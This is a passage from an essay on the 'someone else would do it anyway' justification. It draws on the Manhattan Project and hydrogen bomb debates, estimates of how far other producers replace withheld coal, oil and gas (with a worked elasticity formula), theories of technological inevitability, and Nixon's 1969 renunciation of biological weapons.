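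The security officers produced a thick file accusing Rotblat of being a Soviet spy. He showed that its main claims were false, but they still forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving. He and James Chadwick, the head of the British delegation, agreed to say that he was leaving because he was worried about his wife in Poland. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. His departure does not seem to have slowed work on the bomb, and since his colleagues did not know the reason for it, it could not encourage any of them to follow. Dow's quiet exit from napalm production was similar in this respect.

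Rotblat gathered other scientists' reasons for staying from conversations before and long after he left the project. The most common was curiosity. Scientists wanted to know whether their calculations were right, and thought debate about the bomb's use should wait until after the test. Others believed the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and put off their objections until peace came. A third group agreed the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat adds that all these people belonged to a minority with a social conscience, and that most of the scientists were content to let others decide how to use their work.

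He was writing forty years later about people whose choice he had rejected, so his list may be unkind. But nobody on it says that another physicist would have taken their place, or that another country would otherwise have built the bomb. With Germany gone, no rival was close enough to make the race argument urgent, and the reasons people gave were mostly about Japan or about themselves.

### The reasons that replaced Germany

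The most serious of the new reasons was the war with Japan. People were still dying every day in Asia, and American commanders were preparing to invade Japan in November 1945. If the bomb could make an invasion unnecessary, stopping work on it would have led to a great many deaths, Japanese as well as American. Japan did surrender within days of the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but the Soviet Union had also just declared war on it, and historians still argue about which mattered more. Like Doan's defence of napalm, this defence depends on the claim that the weapon does more good than harm, and it does not require a rival.

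Teller offered very different reasons. In July 1945 Szilard sent him a petition about the use of the bomb, and Teller declined to sign. Teller (1945), in *Edward Teller’s Reply to Szilard’s Request*, said that he had "no hope of clearing my conscience", and that he had worked on the bomb because the problems interested him. He could not claim to have acted out of duty, because duty could have kept him out of such work but could not have drawn him into it against his inclinations. He added that he would quit if Szilard persuaded him that the moral objections were valid. (One published transcription has "keep working" instead of "quit working", but "quit" makes much better sense of the passage.)

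Szilard had not persuaded Teller, who saw no chance of outlawing any single weapon. Teller thought the more decisive a weapon was, the more surely people would use it in a real conflict, whatever agreements they had signed. He believed the only hope was to abolish war, and that using the bomb in combat might even help by showing everyone how terrible the next war would be. He also thought scientists had no special right to decide on the bomb's use just because they happened to have invented it. He compared trying to do so to tying "the little toe of the ghost" to the bottle from which they had just helped it escape.

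This comes close to an inevitability claim, because if agreements are hopeless, no refusal can keep the weapon out of the world for long. But Teller needed the claim only to reject Szilard's objections. He had already said that he was building the bomb out of curiosity. *Martian perspectives* (Wellerstein, 2012) quotes Teller's second thoughts from his memoirs, written some fifty years later. By then he no longer thought that releasing the ghost had been terrible. He wrote that it had been the scientists' job, and that this had become clearer to him when he learned how far the Soviet Union had got with its own bomb. The Soviet Union had played no part in his letter. He also conceded that Szilard had been right about scientists' special responsibility, and that they should have worked out how to demonstrate the bomb over Tokyo.

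J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos, gave the fullest list of motives in a speech to its scientists on 2 November 1945. *Farewell, Los Alamos* (Oppenheimer, 2023), a modern printing of the speech, begins the list with the fear that the enemy would get the bomb first, which "wore off a little" once it was clear that the Allies would win. Oppenheimer also lists curiosity and a sense of adventure, and approves of both. Some people had argued that the world should know what was possible and deal with it, instead of living under an unrealised threat. The last motive is the better-us argument, the feeling that atomic weapons had a better chance of leading to a reasonable solution if the United States developed them than if anyone else did. Oppenheimer said he had used all of these arguments himself at one time or another.

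He then set them aside and said the real reason was that the work was an "organic necessity": "If you are a scientist, you cannot stop such a thing." Scientists, he went on, believe that it is good to find out how the world works and to give mankind the greatest possible power over it. In its introduction to *Oppenheimer's Farewell Speech* (Oppenheimer, 1945), the Nuclear Museum takes him to be justifying the bomb as inevitable, but he does not predict that somebody else would have built it. He is describing a vocation to learn about nature, which does not obviously require anyone to turn the knowledge into a weapon, and Rotblat, who was also a scientist, did stop.

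Oppenheimer also did not think that atomic arsenals were unavoidable. Later in the same speech he proposed an international atomic energy commission, forced exchanges of scientists between countries, and "that no bombs be made". He could hardly have proposed this if he had believed that all nations would arm themselves regardless of any agreement.

Momentum also mattered, though people tend not to offer it as a justification. The project had cost about two billion dollars, and some of its supporters argued that Congress and the public would expect a return. A committee of seven scientists at the Chicago laboratory answered this argument in *The Franck Report, June 11, 1945* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945). They replied that Americans had also paid for large stocks of poison gas and did not want to use them, and that the public could understand that a weapon might be ready only for an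 extreme emergency.

### Scientists who thought the reason had expired

The Franck committee, which included Szilard, wrote that the main motive for developing the bomb had been fear of Germany. Its members did not regret the work, but they argued that a weapon built to deter Hitler should not automatically be used for another purpose. They asked the government to demonstrate it to the world on a desert or barren island before considering an attack on Japan. They warned that an unannounced attack would destroy the trust needed for an international agreement and start an arms race.

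The Franck Report also considered what America should do if no agreement was possible. It argued that if the race was inevitable, America had every reason to delay its beginning and extend its own lead. Other countries would then have to enter "reluctantly, on the basis of guesswork", without knowing that a bomb would work. Inevitability could therefore be a reason to wait, although people usually cite it as a reason to go ahead at once. The report allowed for an exception if the American public would not pay for further research without seeing a demonstration, since leaks might then push other countries into starting the race while America fell behind.

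*A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), dated 17 July, was shorter and more openly moral. Szilard and 69 colleagues said that they had feared an atomic attack on the United States, and that Germany's defeat had averted the danger. They asked the president not to use the bomb on Japan unless he had published the terms of surrender and Japan had refused them. They argued that America's lead carried an "obligation of restraint".

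The signers of Szilard's petition accepted that an atomic attack might become necessary, and they did not ask for work on the bomb to stop. Their case is still a good test of whether people who justify a project by a race will reconsider it when the race ends. Szilard had been a leading advocate of starting the project because of the German threat, and he reconsidered the case for the bomb when Germany was beaten. Some of the officials who had relied on the same threat were less willing to do so. A censor inked out a sentence of the Franck committee's report, and the army drew up lists that sorted the petition's signers into "Important" and "Not Important".

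### What would have happened without the project?

Germany would almost certainly not have had a bomb before its defeat, even if the Americans had never started. The Germans had judged the task too hard without knowing how far the Americans would get, so American work did not deter them. Someone who joined the project in 1942 for fear of a German bomb was therefore mistaken, but the evidence at the time justified that fear. This justification was much weaker by December 1944 and no longer applied by May 1945.

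Another country would probably have built the bomb later. The Franck Report pointed out that the basic facts of fission were common knowledge, and that Soviet scientists had understood the implications in 1940. In Britain, the MAUD Report had concluded in 1941 that a bomb was feasible. However, Britain lacked the resources to build one alone during the war, and Germany had considered the cost and decided against it. Without fear of Hitler or proof that a bomb would work, a government might have hesitated for years before spending so much. A delay of five or ten years would have spared Hiroshima and Nagasaki, though it might also have prolonged the war with Japan.

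The American effort also helped bring about a rival bomb. The Soviet Union began a small programme during the war, partly because its spies had reported on British and American work, and turned it into a crash programme after Hiroshima. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviets details of the plutonium bomb, and their first device was largely a copy of it. Historians commonly estimate that espionage saved them a year or two. The American bomb also showed the Soviets that such a weapon could work and gave them a strong reason to want one. Milestone Documents' *General Advisory Committee Report on the Building of the H-Bomb* dates the first Soviet test to 29 August 1949, just over four years after Hiroshima. The Franck committee had guessed that rivals would need three or four years.

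### The hydrogen bomb

That test revived the race argument with a new opponent. Some American scientists and officials now wanted a crash programme to build the "Super", or hydrogen bomb, in which an ordinary atomic bomb would set off a far larger explosion by fusing a heavy form of hydrogen. In October 1949 the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear programme, asked its General Advisory Committee of scientists, chaired by Oppenheimer, whether to start one.

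All eight members present at the General Advisory Committee's 1949 meeting opposed an all-out effort to develop the hydrogen bomb. The committee estimated that such an effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years (General Advisory Committee, 1949). Once anyone had solved the problem of igniting the fuel, only the difficulty of delivering the bomb would limit the size of the explosion. The committee still wanted more fissionable material and more atomic weapons for the battlefield.

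The members disagreed about what the country should promise. Six, including Oppenheimer and the president of Harvard, James Conant, thought the United States should commit unconditionally to not building the Super, which they said might become "a weapon of genocide". The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called the Super "an evil thing considered in any light", but wanted to invite other nations to join in a pledge. Their proposal was close to a conditional commitment, a promise to hold back if named rivals verifiably do the same. Fermi and Rabi thought formal inspections would be unnecessary because existing instruments would probably detect a test.

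The majority accepted that the Soviets might build the Super even if America did not, but said that an American Super would not deter them from trying. If the Soviets used one, the majority argued, America could retaliate just as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs. The dispute was therefore more about how much harm would follow if the Soviets built the Super first than about whether they would build it.

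Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, thought an attacker armed with the Super, the proposed hydrogen bomb, could do immense harm. In *The Chairman of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (McMahon) to President Truman*, he accused the scientists who opposed the Super of inconsistency. He asked why they especially objected to it if it could do no more than existing bombs, and how existing bombs could be an adequate reply if it was a wholly new order of weapon. He calculated that destroying 1,000 square miles would take one Super or about 143 ordinary atomic bombs. An attacker with a few Supers could destroy the largest cities and have hundreds of smaller bombs left for the airfields from which America would retaliate.

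McMahon also complained that scientists who had correctly predicted an early Soviet atomic bomb were now saying that the Super might take the Soviets a decade. American intelligence had just been wrong by three years about the date of the first Soviet test, and he thought the country could not risk another such mistake. He dismissed the proposed pledge as a paper promise, because the Soviets could make the necessary materials in small reactors that inspectors would struggle to find. He did agree that arms races lead to war, and he urged Truman to use the horror of the Super to press for international control. But he believed that catastrophe was "all but certain" if Russia got the Super first.

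Lewis Strauss (1949), a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, made the same case more briefly in *Letter to President Harry S Truman*. He argued that if the United States renounced the weapon, the Soviets could easily end up as its only owners, and he doubted that the Kremlin would even believe the renunciation. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) called sole Soviet possession "intolerable". On 31 January 1950, Truman (1950) announced in *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* that work on the weapon would continue until there was a satisfactory plan for international control. On the same day he ordered a review of American strategy, which produced the National Security Council's *NSC 68*. In the order, he called the Soviets' capability to make fission bombs "probable" but their capability to make hydrogen bombs only "possible".

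Later evidence about the Soviet programme supports McMahon and Strauss on the factual premise. A purely unilateral American refusal would probably not have stopped the Soviet hydrogen bomb. Soviet physicists had been studying such a weapon since the 1940s, well before Truman's announcement, and Fuchs had passed them American ideas about it. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet weapon and later became a dissident, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have taken American restraint for a trick or a weakness and continued.

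Even so, the physicist Herbert York, who had directed an American weapons laboratory, concluded in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975) that the committee's advice had been basically correct. The test dates help show why someone might think so. The United States tested its first true hydrogen device in November 1952, two years and nine months after Truman's decision. The Soviets tested a smaller bomb that used some fusion in August 1953, and a full two-stage hydrogen bomb in November 1955. If America had waited until the 1953 test, which its monitors did detect, and then taken the same two years and nine months, it would have had its own hydrogen device in about May 1956, six months after the Soviets. In the meantime it would have had far more atomic bombs than they did, including a design of about half a megaton, roughly as powerful as the Soviet bomb of 1953.

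This estimate assumes that American designers would have found the crucial idea as quickly in 1954 as they did in 1951. It also leaves out what the Soviets might have gained politically from being first. Truman could not have known in 1950 that the gap would be so short, and officials who had just underestimated the Soviets by three years had reason to be cautious. But McMahon's prediction of near-certain catastrophe looks much too strong, and that prediction, more than the likelihood of a Soviet Super, made the crash programme seem unavoidable.

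Sakharov's testimony is also more relevant to the majority's proposal than to Fermi and Rabi's. Stalin might have exploited a unilateral American promise, but he might also have rejected or broken a mutual one. Truman's government never proposed the mutual pledge to Moscow, so it did not find out how he would respond.

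## How much withheld coal, oil and gas do other producers replace?

Truman's government could only guess how Moscow would respond to American restraint. Fossil fuels are easier to study because they trade on large markets, and economists have spent decades estimating how buyers and sellers respond to prices. Estimates of how much withheld fuel other producers replace vary widely, but even those published by the Norwegian oil industry are below 100 per cent.

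### The argument in Australia and Norway

In 2023 opponents of two export coal mines challenged the Australian environment minister, Tanya Plibersek, in the Federal Court. Part of her defence was that other countries would supply the coal if Australia did not. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, has similarly warned that replacing Australian resources with "resources that are less clean from other countries" would increase global emissions. The economist John Quiggin notes in The Conversation that past prime ministers and the coal industry made similar claims for decades.

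Australian critics call this the "drug dealer's defence", because it would also excuse a dealer whose customers would otherwise buy from somebody else. According to an ABC News report reproduced in Pam (2024), *Coal mine climate change case*, Plibersek also used what environmentalists call the "drop in the ocean" argument, that the emissions from the mines are too small to matter. Whether that is true doesn't depend on whether anyone would replace the coal.

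Norwegian producers usually give figures for this claim. *Emission effect of cutting Norwegian offshore production* (2021), the industry body Offshore Norge's summary of research by the consultancy Rystad Energy, says that other producers would replace 91 per cent of a cut in Norwegian oil. It adds that producing the replacement oil would emit more greenhouse gas, and that cutting Norway's oil and gas output would therefore probably raise global emissions. This combines the replacement argument with the better-us argument.

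The Norwegian government has also used Rystad's figures. Its website, Regjeringen, has the oil ministry's calculations for development plans the ministry handled between autumn 2021 and October 2022. Burning the oil and gas from these projects would release about 341 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. The ministry calculated that the projects would still cut net emissions by 14.9 million tonnes, because their oil and gas would displace other fuel.

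### Deriving the replacement rate

Suppose a small oil producer withholds some of its output. Buyers compete for what is left, and the price rises. Other producers then find it worthwhile to pump more, while buyers drive less, buy more efficient cars or switch to something else. The price stops rising when the extra output and the drop in consumption together equal the amount withheld.

Let e_s be the percentage by which other producers increase their output when the price rises by 1 per cent, and let e_d be the percentage by which buyers reduce their consumption. Economists call these the elasticities of supply and demand. (They usually write the demand elasticity as a negative number, but here e_d is just the size of the reduction.) Because the producer is small, the other producers' output is roughly equal to the whole market, *Q*. If the price rises by a fraction *x*, other producers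 add e_s × *x* × *Q* and buyers cut e_d × *x* × *Q*. Together these must equal the withheld amount, *q*:

*q* = (e_s + e_d) × *x* × *Q*

The replacement rate is the other producers' part of this total:

*r* = e_s ÷ (e_s + e_d)

For example, suppose a producer withholds 750,000 barrels a day from a market of 100 million barrels a day, with e_s = 0.5 and e_d = 0.25. The price rises by 1 per cent, other producers add 500,000 barrels a day, and buyers use 250,000 fewer. Other producers therefore replace two thirds of the withheld oil, and the remaining third is never burned.

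The rate reaches 100 per cent only if buyers ignore the price (e_d is zero) or rivals can expand production without limit at the same price (e_s is infinite). Prest, Fell and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating the Emissions Reductions from Supply-side Fossil Fuel Interventions*, derive the same formula and consider both conditions implausible for oil. The first would mean that nobody would drive less or buy an electric car however high the oil price rose, and the second that changes in demand never affected the oil price.

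Quiggin's objection to the drug dealer's defence concerns the second condition. He thinks the defence works quite well for street dealers but less well for coal exporters. Dealing takes little skill and pays better than the minimum wage, so when the police arrest one dealer, another soon takes over at about the same cost. Coal mines have very different costs, and Australia's coking coal mines, which supply steelmakers, mostly have some of the lowest. A mine that replaced one of them would probably have higher costs and need a higher price, so buyers would buy less coal. (He admits that the coal used in power stations is more complicated, because much of its price reflects quality.) Quiggin also notes that most global banks and insurers now refuse to back new coal projects, which should make it harder for competitors to expand.

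### The main estimates

Nobody can observe the replacement directly. If a well in New Mexico closes and a producer on another continent pumps half a barrel more, nothing identifies that half-barrel as a response to the closure. Researchers therefore estimate replacement with models, and their results depend heavily on the elasticities they choose.

Erickson and Lazarus (2014), in *Impact of the Keystone XL pipeline on global oil markets*, studied a proposed pipeline for carrying oil from Canada's oil sands. Because this concerns adding oil instead of withholding it, the replacement question is reversed and becomes how much other oil each additional barrel would displace. Davis (2014), in *Keystone XL, global oil supplies, and climate implications of fossil fuel infrastructure*, reports their finding that each additional barrel would increase world consumption by 0.6 barrels, which means it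 would displace only 0.4. Erickson and Lazarus estimated that the pipeline could increase annual emissions by between almost nothing and 110 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. The US State Department's range was 1 to 27 million tonnes, but it left out the effect on world oil prices.

The range starts near zero because trains might have carried all the same oil, in which case blocking the pipeline would have kept none of it in the ground. A defender of the pipeline could therefore argue that the oil would reach the market anyway, or that other oil would replace it if it did not. These claims need separate evidence, because the first depends on railways and the second on the world oil market.

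The analyst Michael Levi objected that the 0.6 figure depended on the researchers' assumption that oil would cost about $101 a barrel. Their reply, *A critique of our Keystone paper is probably not precisely correct, either* (Lazarus and Erickson, 2014), acknowledged that producers would respond far more strongly if oil cost between $65 and $75. The upper estimate would then fall to 54 million tonnes. Oil did fall below $65 before the end of 2014, which supports Levi's objection.

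*Climate Policies in a Fossil Fuel Producing Country* (Fæhn, Hagem and colleagues, 2014) modelled what would happen if Norway cut its oil production. For every 100 tonnes of carbon dioxide in the withheld oil, extra oil from other countries would add back about 55 tonnes. Higher oil prices would also lead some buyers to switch to coal and gas, adding back another 9. After a small adjustment for emissions from extraction, the net reduction is about 35 tonnes.

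Prest and colleagues averaged 21 published estimates of how buyers respond to the oil price and nine of how producers respond. These averages imply that other producers replace 56 per cent of withheld oil. They then ran 1.53 million simulations with different combinations of price responses and sources of oil, and withholding oil reduced net emissions in nearly 99 per cent of them. Their central estimates put the reduction at 40 to 50 per cent of the withheld barrel's total emissions.

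The highest replacement rates come from Rystad Energy's *Breidablikk emissions study* (2024), written for Equinor, which operates the North Sea field. It finds that other producers would replace 87 per cent of the field's oil and 74 per cent of its gas. It concludes that producing from the field reduces global emissions by 1 million tonnes over its lifetime, although the field's own oil and gas would account for 107 million tonnes.

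| Estimate | e_s | e_d | Share replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lazarus and Erickson, oil at about $101 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 39% |
| Lazarus and Erickson, oil at $65–75 | 0.85 | 0.20 | 81% |
| Fæhn and colleagues, Norwegian oil | 0.50 | 0.50 | 55% |
| Prest and colleagues, oil | 0.42 | 0.33 | 56% |
| Rystad Energy, oil | 0.80 | 0.12 | 87% |
| Rystad Energy, gas | 1.80 | 0.64 | 74% |

The two Keystone percentages come from putting the researchers' elasticities into the formula. The formula alone would give 50 per cent for Norway, but the rate is 55 per cent because Fæhn and colleagues treat OPEC as a dominant seller that adjusts its output to maximise its income.

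### Why the estimates differ

Rystad's replacement rate for oil is so high because its demand elasticity equals the lowest of the 21 estimates that Prest and colleagues collected, and its supply elasticity is well above the highest of their nine. There is some reason to expect producers to respond more strongly to price by 2035, the year Rystad is modelling, because if demand for oil falls, more of the world's cheap oil will be idle and ready to fill a gap. But demand would fall largely because drivers had alternatives such as electric cars, which would also make them more responsive to price. Prest and colleagues point out that the stronger response from producers would raise the replacement rate, while the stronger response from drivers would lower it. Rystad's model includes little of the change in drivers' response.

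Assumptions about OPEC can matter even more. If OPEC kept its output fixed, the net reduction in the Norwegian study would rise from 35 per cent to 49. If it instead kept the price fixed, by pumping enough to replace whatever Norway withheld, the reduction would be almost zero. This is the closest thing in the oil market to rivals who can expand without limit at the same price. OPEC would need enough spare capacity and would have to be willing to use it for as long as Norway held back. It has tried to defend prices at various times, but it would be surprising if it managed this for decades.

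The time horizon matters because neither consumers nor producers can adjust much in the first few months. Drivers still have the same cars, and a new oilfield takes years to develop. Prest and colleagues use long-run elasticities for this reason. A short horizon can also leave out much of a field's output. Oil Change International's *Effective, equitable, and 1.5°C-aligned Norwegian oil and gas policy* (2023) criticises an earlier Rystad report, written for the oil ministry, for basing its results on market conditions in 2030. The campaign group calculates from Rystad's database that companies would extract 70 per cent of the oil and gas in new Norwegian fields after 2030.

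Oil Change International also argues that Rystad is wrong to assume that new Norwegian fields would push more expensive ones out of the market, because a company that has already paid for platforms and wells will keep pumping as long as the price covers its running costs. This is reasonable for existing fields, and it suggests that new production displaces less than Rystad thinks. It matters less for other companies' undeveloped fields, because a lower price could still persuade them not to invest.

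Norwegian companies now routinely make these calculations. DNV (2025), assessing fields for ConocoPhillips, estimates both gross and net emissions using a method the energy ministry set out that year. OKEA's *Klimagassutslipp fra Statfjord og Cook i Talisker området* (2026) also reports both. An assessment on Equinor's website describes the net figure as rather uncertain and mostly dependent on how the market responds. The gross figure is much easier to check because it depends mainly on how much oil and gas the fields produce.

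### Cleaner barrels, displaced coal and energy security

Withholding a cleaner fuel can raise emissions, even though people burn less fuel in total, if the replacement is dirty enough. This gives producers a good reply to the charge that they ignore partial replacement.

Oil from different producers usually differs too little in emissions for withholding the cleaner oil to raise the total. Norwegian companies emit relatively little when they produce oil, but about three quarters of an average barrel's emissions come from its final use, mostly burning it, and these vary much less from field to field. Prest and colleagues estimate total emissions of 480 kilograms per barrel for European oil and 520 for the world average, so withholding European oil would raise emissions only if other producers replaced more than 92 per cent of it. They put the replacement rate at 56 per cent, which means withholding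 a European barrel avoids about 190 kilograms. Even if all of that replacement came from Canada's oil sands, at 650 kilograms a barrel, withholding would still avoid about 115.

Rystad reaches the opposite conclusion for Breidablikk by combining cleaner production with a high replacement rate. It estimates that the field saves 4.2 kilograms of emissions per barrel of oil and gas, compared with gross emissions of 455 kilograms. But no estimate of the oil market is accurate to within two percentage points, and if the replacement rate for the field's oil were 85 per cent instead of 87, with Rystad's other assumptions unchanged, the saving would become an increase of about the same size.

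Wood Mackenzie, a consultancy, studied the same question for the Norwegian producer Aker BP in 2024, after courts had invalidated the permits for three Norwegian developments. It found that imports would increase emissions by 230 million tonnes between 2024 and 2040 if they fully replaced future Norwegian production, according to the trade magazine Offshore. Because the calculation assumes full replacement, it cannot be evidence that imports would replace all of the lost production.

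The case for producing gas is stronger. Gas emits much less than coal when power stations burn it, so a gas shortage could raise emissions if they went back to coal. Fæhn and colleagues left gas out of their study because they could not tell which way the effect would go. Rystad assumes that when extra Norwegian gas makes gas cheaper, 70 per cent of the energy it displaces is coal and 30 per cent is renewable. Gas is only 2.5 per cent of Breidablikk's resources but provides 60 per cent of the claimed reduction in emissions. Without the displaced coal and renewables, Rystad's other figures imply that the gas would slightly increase emissions.

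Oil Change International replies that solar or onshore wind is already the cheapest source of new electricity in countries that generate 96 per cent of the world's power. Extra gas is therefore more likely to compete with renewables, but a country with plenty of coal plants and few transmission lines may still burn coal when gas is scarce. The argument that coal would replace withheld gas probably holds in some countries for some years, but it gets weaker as coal plants close, and a government cannot use it to justify approving coal mines.

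Another reply is energy security, which gives a reason for wanting the fuel instead of denying the harm. It is also hard to reconcile with the replacement argument, as Doan's appeal to duty was. In August 2021 Offshore Norge described Europe's gas market as well supplied and named Russian pipelines among the likely substitutes for Norwegian gas. Within a year or so Russia had invaded Ukraine and cut off most of its pipeline gas to Europe. Gas prices reached record levels and Europeans used less gas, though they also imported more by ship and burned somewhat more coal. Norwegian gas was very valuable to Europe then because nobody could easily replace it.

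### What partial replacement does to the moral claim

At a replacement rate of 56 per cent, the argument's factual premise is false, so its moral step need not be considered, and refusing can prevent a large amount of harm. Breidablikk's output is nearly all oil, so the Norwegian estimate for oil should be a fair guide. With a net effect of 35 per cent, its 107 million tonnes of gross emissions would mean about 38 million tonnes of additional emissions, instead of a saving of 1 million.

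A producer can still argue that the benefits of the fuel outweigh the remaining harm. That is a respectable argument, but it requires the producer to weigh the benefits against the harm, which the claim that "someone else will sell it" was supposed to make unnecessary. Quiggin suggests that Plibersek could have argued openly that Australians were unwilling to bear the short-run costs of giving up coal. Voters could then have decided whether they agreed.

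Partial replacement also affects people who try to use less fuel. When Norwegians save oil, the price falls slightly and people elsewhere burn more. Fæhn and colleagues estimate that 100 tonnes saved this way reduce global emissions by only 68 tonnes, yet hardly anyone concludes that saving oil is pointless. Offshore Norge would say that governments should concentrate on demand, because 68 tonnes is better than the 35 achieved by cutting production. But cutting production can still be the better choice if it is cheap. Some of Norway's ageing fields make so little money that closing them early would cost very little, and Fæhn and colleagues calculate that the cheapest way for Norway to reach a given global reduction is to make about two thirds of it by producing less oil.

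As with napalm, the replacement rate falls when more producers hold back. If countries with half the world's oil output jointly withhold some of it and do not pump more when the price rises, only the other half of the industry can respond. With the elasticities from the worked example, the rate then drops from two thirds to one half, and it drops further with each country that joins.

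## Are hazardous technologies inevitable?

Someone building a hazardous new technology can argue that once the necessary knowledge exists, somebody will eventually use it, whereas oil stays in the ground if every producer leaves it there. This inevitability claim draws on technological determinism, an old theory that technical change is the main cause of social change and that it follows its own course, which people can do little to alter. The claim needs the second idea, because the first could be true without it. Steam engines, for example, could have transformed society even if people had been free not to build them.

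People who call a technology inevitable may mean that somebody will eventually discover it, that people will develop it at scale, or that it will come soon and in roughly the form now planned. Physicists, for example, would surely have split the uranium atom eventually. It does not follow that countries would build hundreds of power reactors, and still less that most of these would use ordinary water as a coolant, a design the US Navy had favoured for its submarines.

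A company that says its refusal would change nothing is usually relying on the claim that, even if it refused, the technology would arrive at about the same time and in much the same form. If refusing delayed the technology by twenty years, or led to a safer version, it would change a great deal. But most of the evidence for inevitability supports only the claim that someone would eventually discover the technology.

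### Simultaneous invention

*Are Inventions Inevitable?* (Ogburn and Thomas, 1922) lists 148 inventions and discoveries that several people made independently at about the same time. Kelly (2010) quotes its example of the electric railway, which at least six men claimed to have invented: "Given the railroad and electric motors, is not the electric railroad inevitable?"

Another sociologist, Robert Merton, proposed in 1961 that all scientific discoveries are in principle multiple, so a discovery made only once is the exception that needs explaining. *Classics in Historiography of Science* gives the example of Henry Cavendish, who left many discoveries that remained unknown after his death until other scientists made them again. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton (1963) wrote that discoveries seem to become "virtually inevitable" when the necessary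 knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are paying attention to the problem.

This is good evidence that individual inventors are replaceable. A scientist who resigns will seldom prevent a discovery if a dozen others are working on the same problem. But Merton's condition about attention must still be met, and governments and professions can influence what investigators work on through money, careers and law. If all investigators turn away from a problem, the condition no longer holds.

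An invention can arrive long after the knowledge and tools for it exist. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas notes in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) that people had been weaving for five thousand years before anyone introduced the flying shuttle in 1733. English investors neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them.

Kelly believes that technology follows a largely inevitable course. His essay *Progression of the Inevitable* notes that 23 people invented incandescent bulbs before Edison, but concedes that convincing proof would require running history again and getting the same result. *Are technologies inevitable*, an essay on the Progress Forum website, explains why a second run might differ. Inventors try only some of the vast number of possible combinations of existing technologies, and the combinations that get an early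 lead tend to keep it. But if few combinations are useful, inventors starting from different places may still end up with much the same things.

### Sequence and competition

The economist Robert Heilbroner argued in *Do Machines Make History?* (1967) that technologies follow a fixed sequence. Nobody could have built a nuclear power station before people had mastered electricity. Inventors rarely leap far beyond what their contemporaries know, and they depend on what their contemporaries can make. James Watt, for instance, could not produce a good steam engine until John Wilkinson could bore an accurate cylinder.

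A technological sequence limits what can come next, but it doesn't determine when the next step will come or whether anyone will take it. Heilbroner also thought technological determinism applied mainly to a period when capitalism had freed technical change and societies had few means of guiding it. On this view, technology is hard to stop partly because nobody has built the institutions that could stop it.

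In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe proposed that competition between states might leave even well-governed societies little choice about which technologies they adopt. A state that declines a technology conferring military or economic power may lose wealth, territory or influence to a state that adopts it. It then has to copy its rival or accept decline, so powerful technologies spread over time even if most people would have preferred to do without them. Dafoe thinks the constraint depends on scale. Engineers and ministries may have plenty of freedom over a particular design even when the system of competing states has very little.

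The history of firearms in Japan fits this theory fairly well. The Tokugawa shoguns restricted them for about 250 years, while the country was mostly at peace and largely closed to foreigners. Historians disagree about how strict the policy was. After American warships arrived in 1853, Japan rearmed with modern weapons within a few decades.

Dafoe's account is the best support for the claim that people will develop a hazardous technology at scale. It is strongest where the technology gives its owner a large advantage that rivals cannot match without it. But it is much less useful for predicting when people will develop the technology or which design they will choose, and it does not rule out an agreement among the rivals.

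### Choices that look like fate

The political theorist Langdon Winner took seriously the feeling that technology is out of control, but attributed it to how people behave. In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), he argued that institutions let unplanned consequences pile up and then adjust their goals to suit the tools they already have. He later compared this to sleepwalking.

In a 1980 essay, Winner described a mechanical tomato harvester that University of California researchers had developed. It handled the fruit roughly, so breeders produced tougher tomatoes. Each machine cost over $50,000, which only large farms could afford, and the number of growers fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973. Growers who were short of workers would probably have wanted some kind of machine, but that does not mean a public university had to develop this one.

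Missile guidance is a better test of Dafoe's theory, because the superpowers were competing intensely. Nuclear missiles became steadily more accurate during the Cold War. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who interviewed many of the designers for *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), found that this took constant lobbying and money. Charles Stark Draper's laboratory at MIT promoted extreme accuracy, and the US Air Force wanted it for attacking Soviet missile silos. The navy needed less accuracy for its first submarine missiles, which it aimed at cities. Airlines used similar guidance equipment but needed only enough accuracy to reach an airport, so their suppliers concentrated on reliability and cost.

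MacKenzie described such a technical trend as a self-fulfilling prophecy. Engineers and officials expect an improvement, so they invest in it, and their investment brings it about. The historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen make a similar point about technological determinism in general. In a remark quoted in Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026), they say that technology may not drive history, but influential people's belief that it does has real consequences. MacKenzie's study shows that even an intense rivalry can leave the form of a weapon open, though it does not show that either superpower could safely have given up missiles.

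### The American renunciation of biological weapons

The United States started a biological weapons programme during the Second World War. By the late 1960s it had a research centre at Fort Detrick in Maryland, a factory at Pine Bluff in Arkansas and stocks of several agents, including the bacteria that cause anthrax and tularaemia. On 25 November 1969 President Nixon renounced all use of biological weapons, limited research to defensive work such as vaccines, and ordered officials to plan the disposal of the stocks. He extended the ban to toxins the following February, and did not ask the Soviet Union for anything in return for either decision.

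Some of his reasons were practical. The weapons were slow and unpredictable, and American nuclear weapons already deterred a biological attack. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson and others also argued that biological weapons could be a cheap way to kill large numbers of people, so a country with a huge nuclear arsenal had no reason to show poorer countries how to make them. Public opinion had turned too, after a nerve gas test in Utah apparently killed thousands of sheep in 1968. The Joint Chiefs of Staff preferred to keep the ability to retaliate in kind.

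The weapons Nixon gave up worked well enough to frighten people who knew about them. In trials in the Pacific in the 1960s, American forces had sprayed live agents that infected caged monkeys many miles downwind. The Soviet government evidently thought such weapons were worth having.

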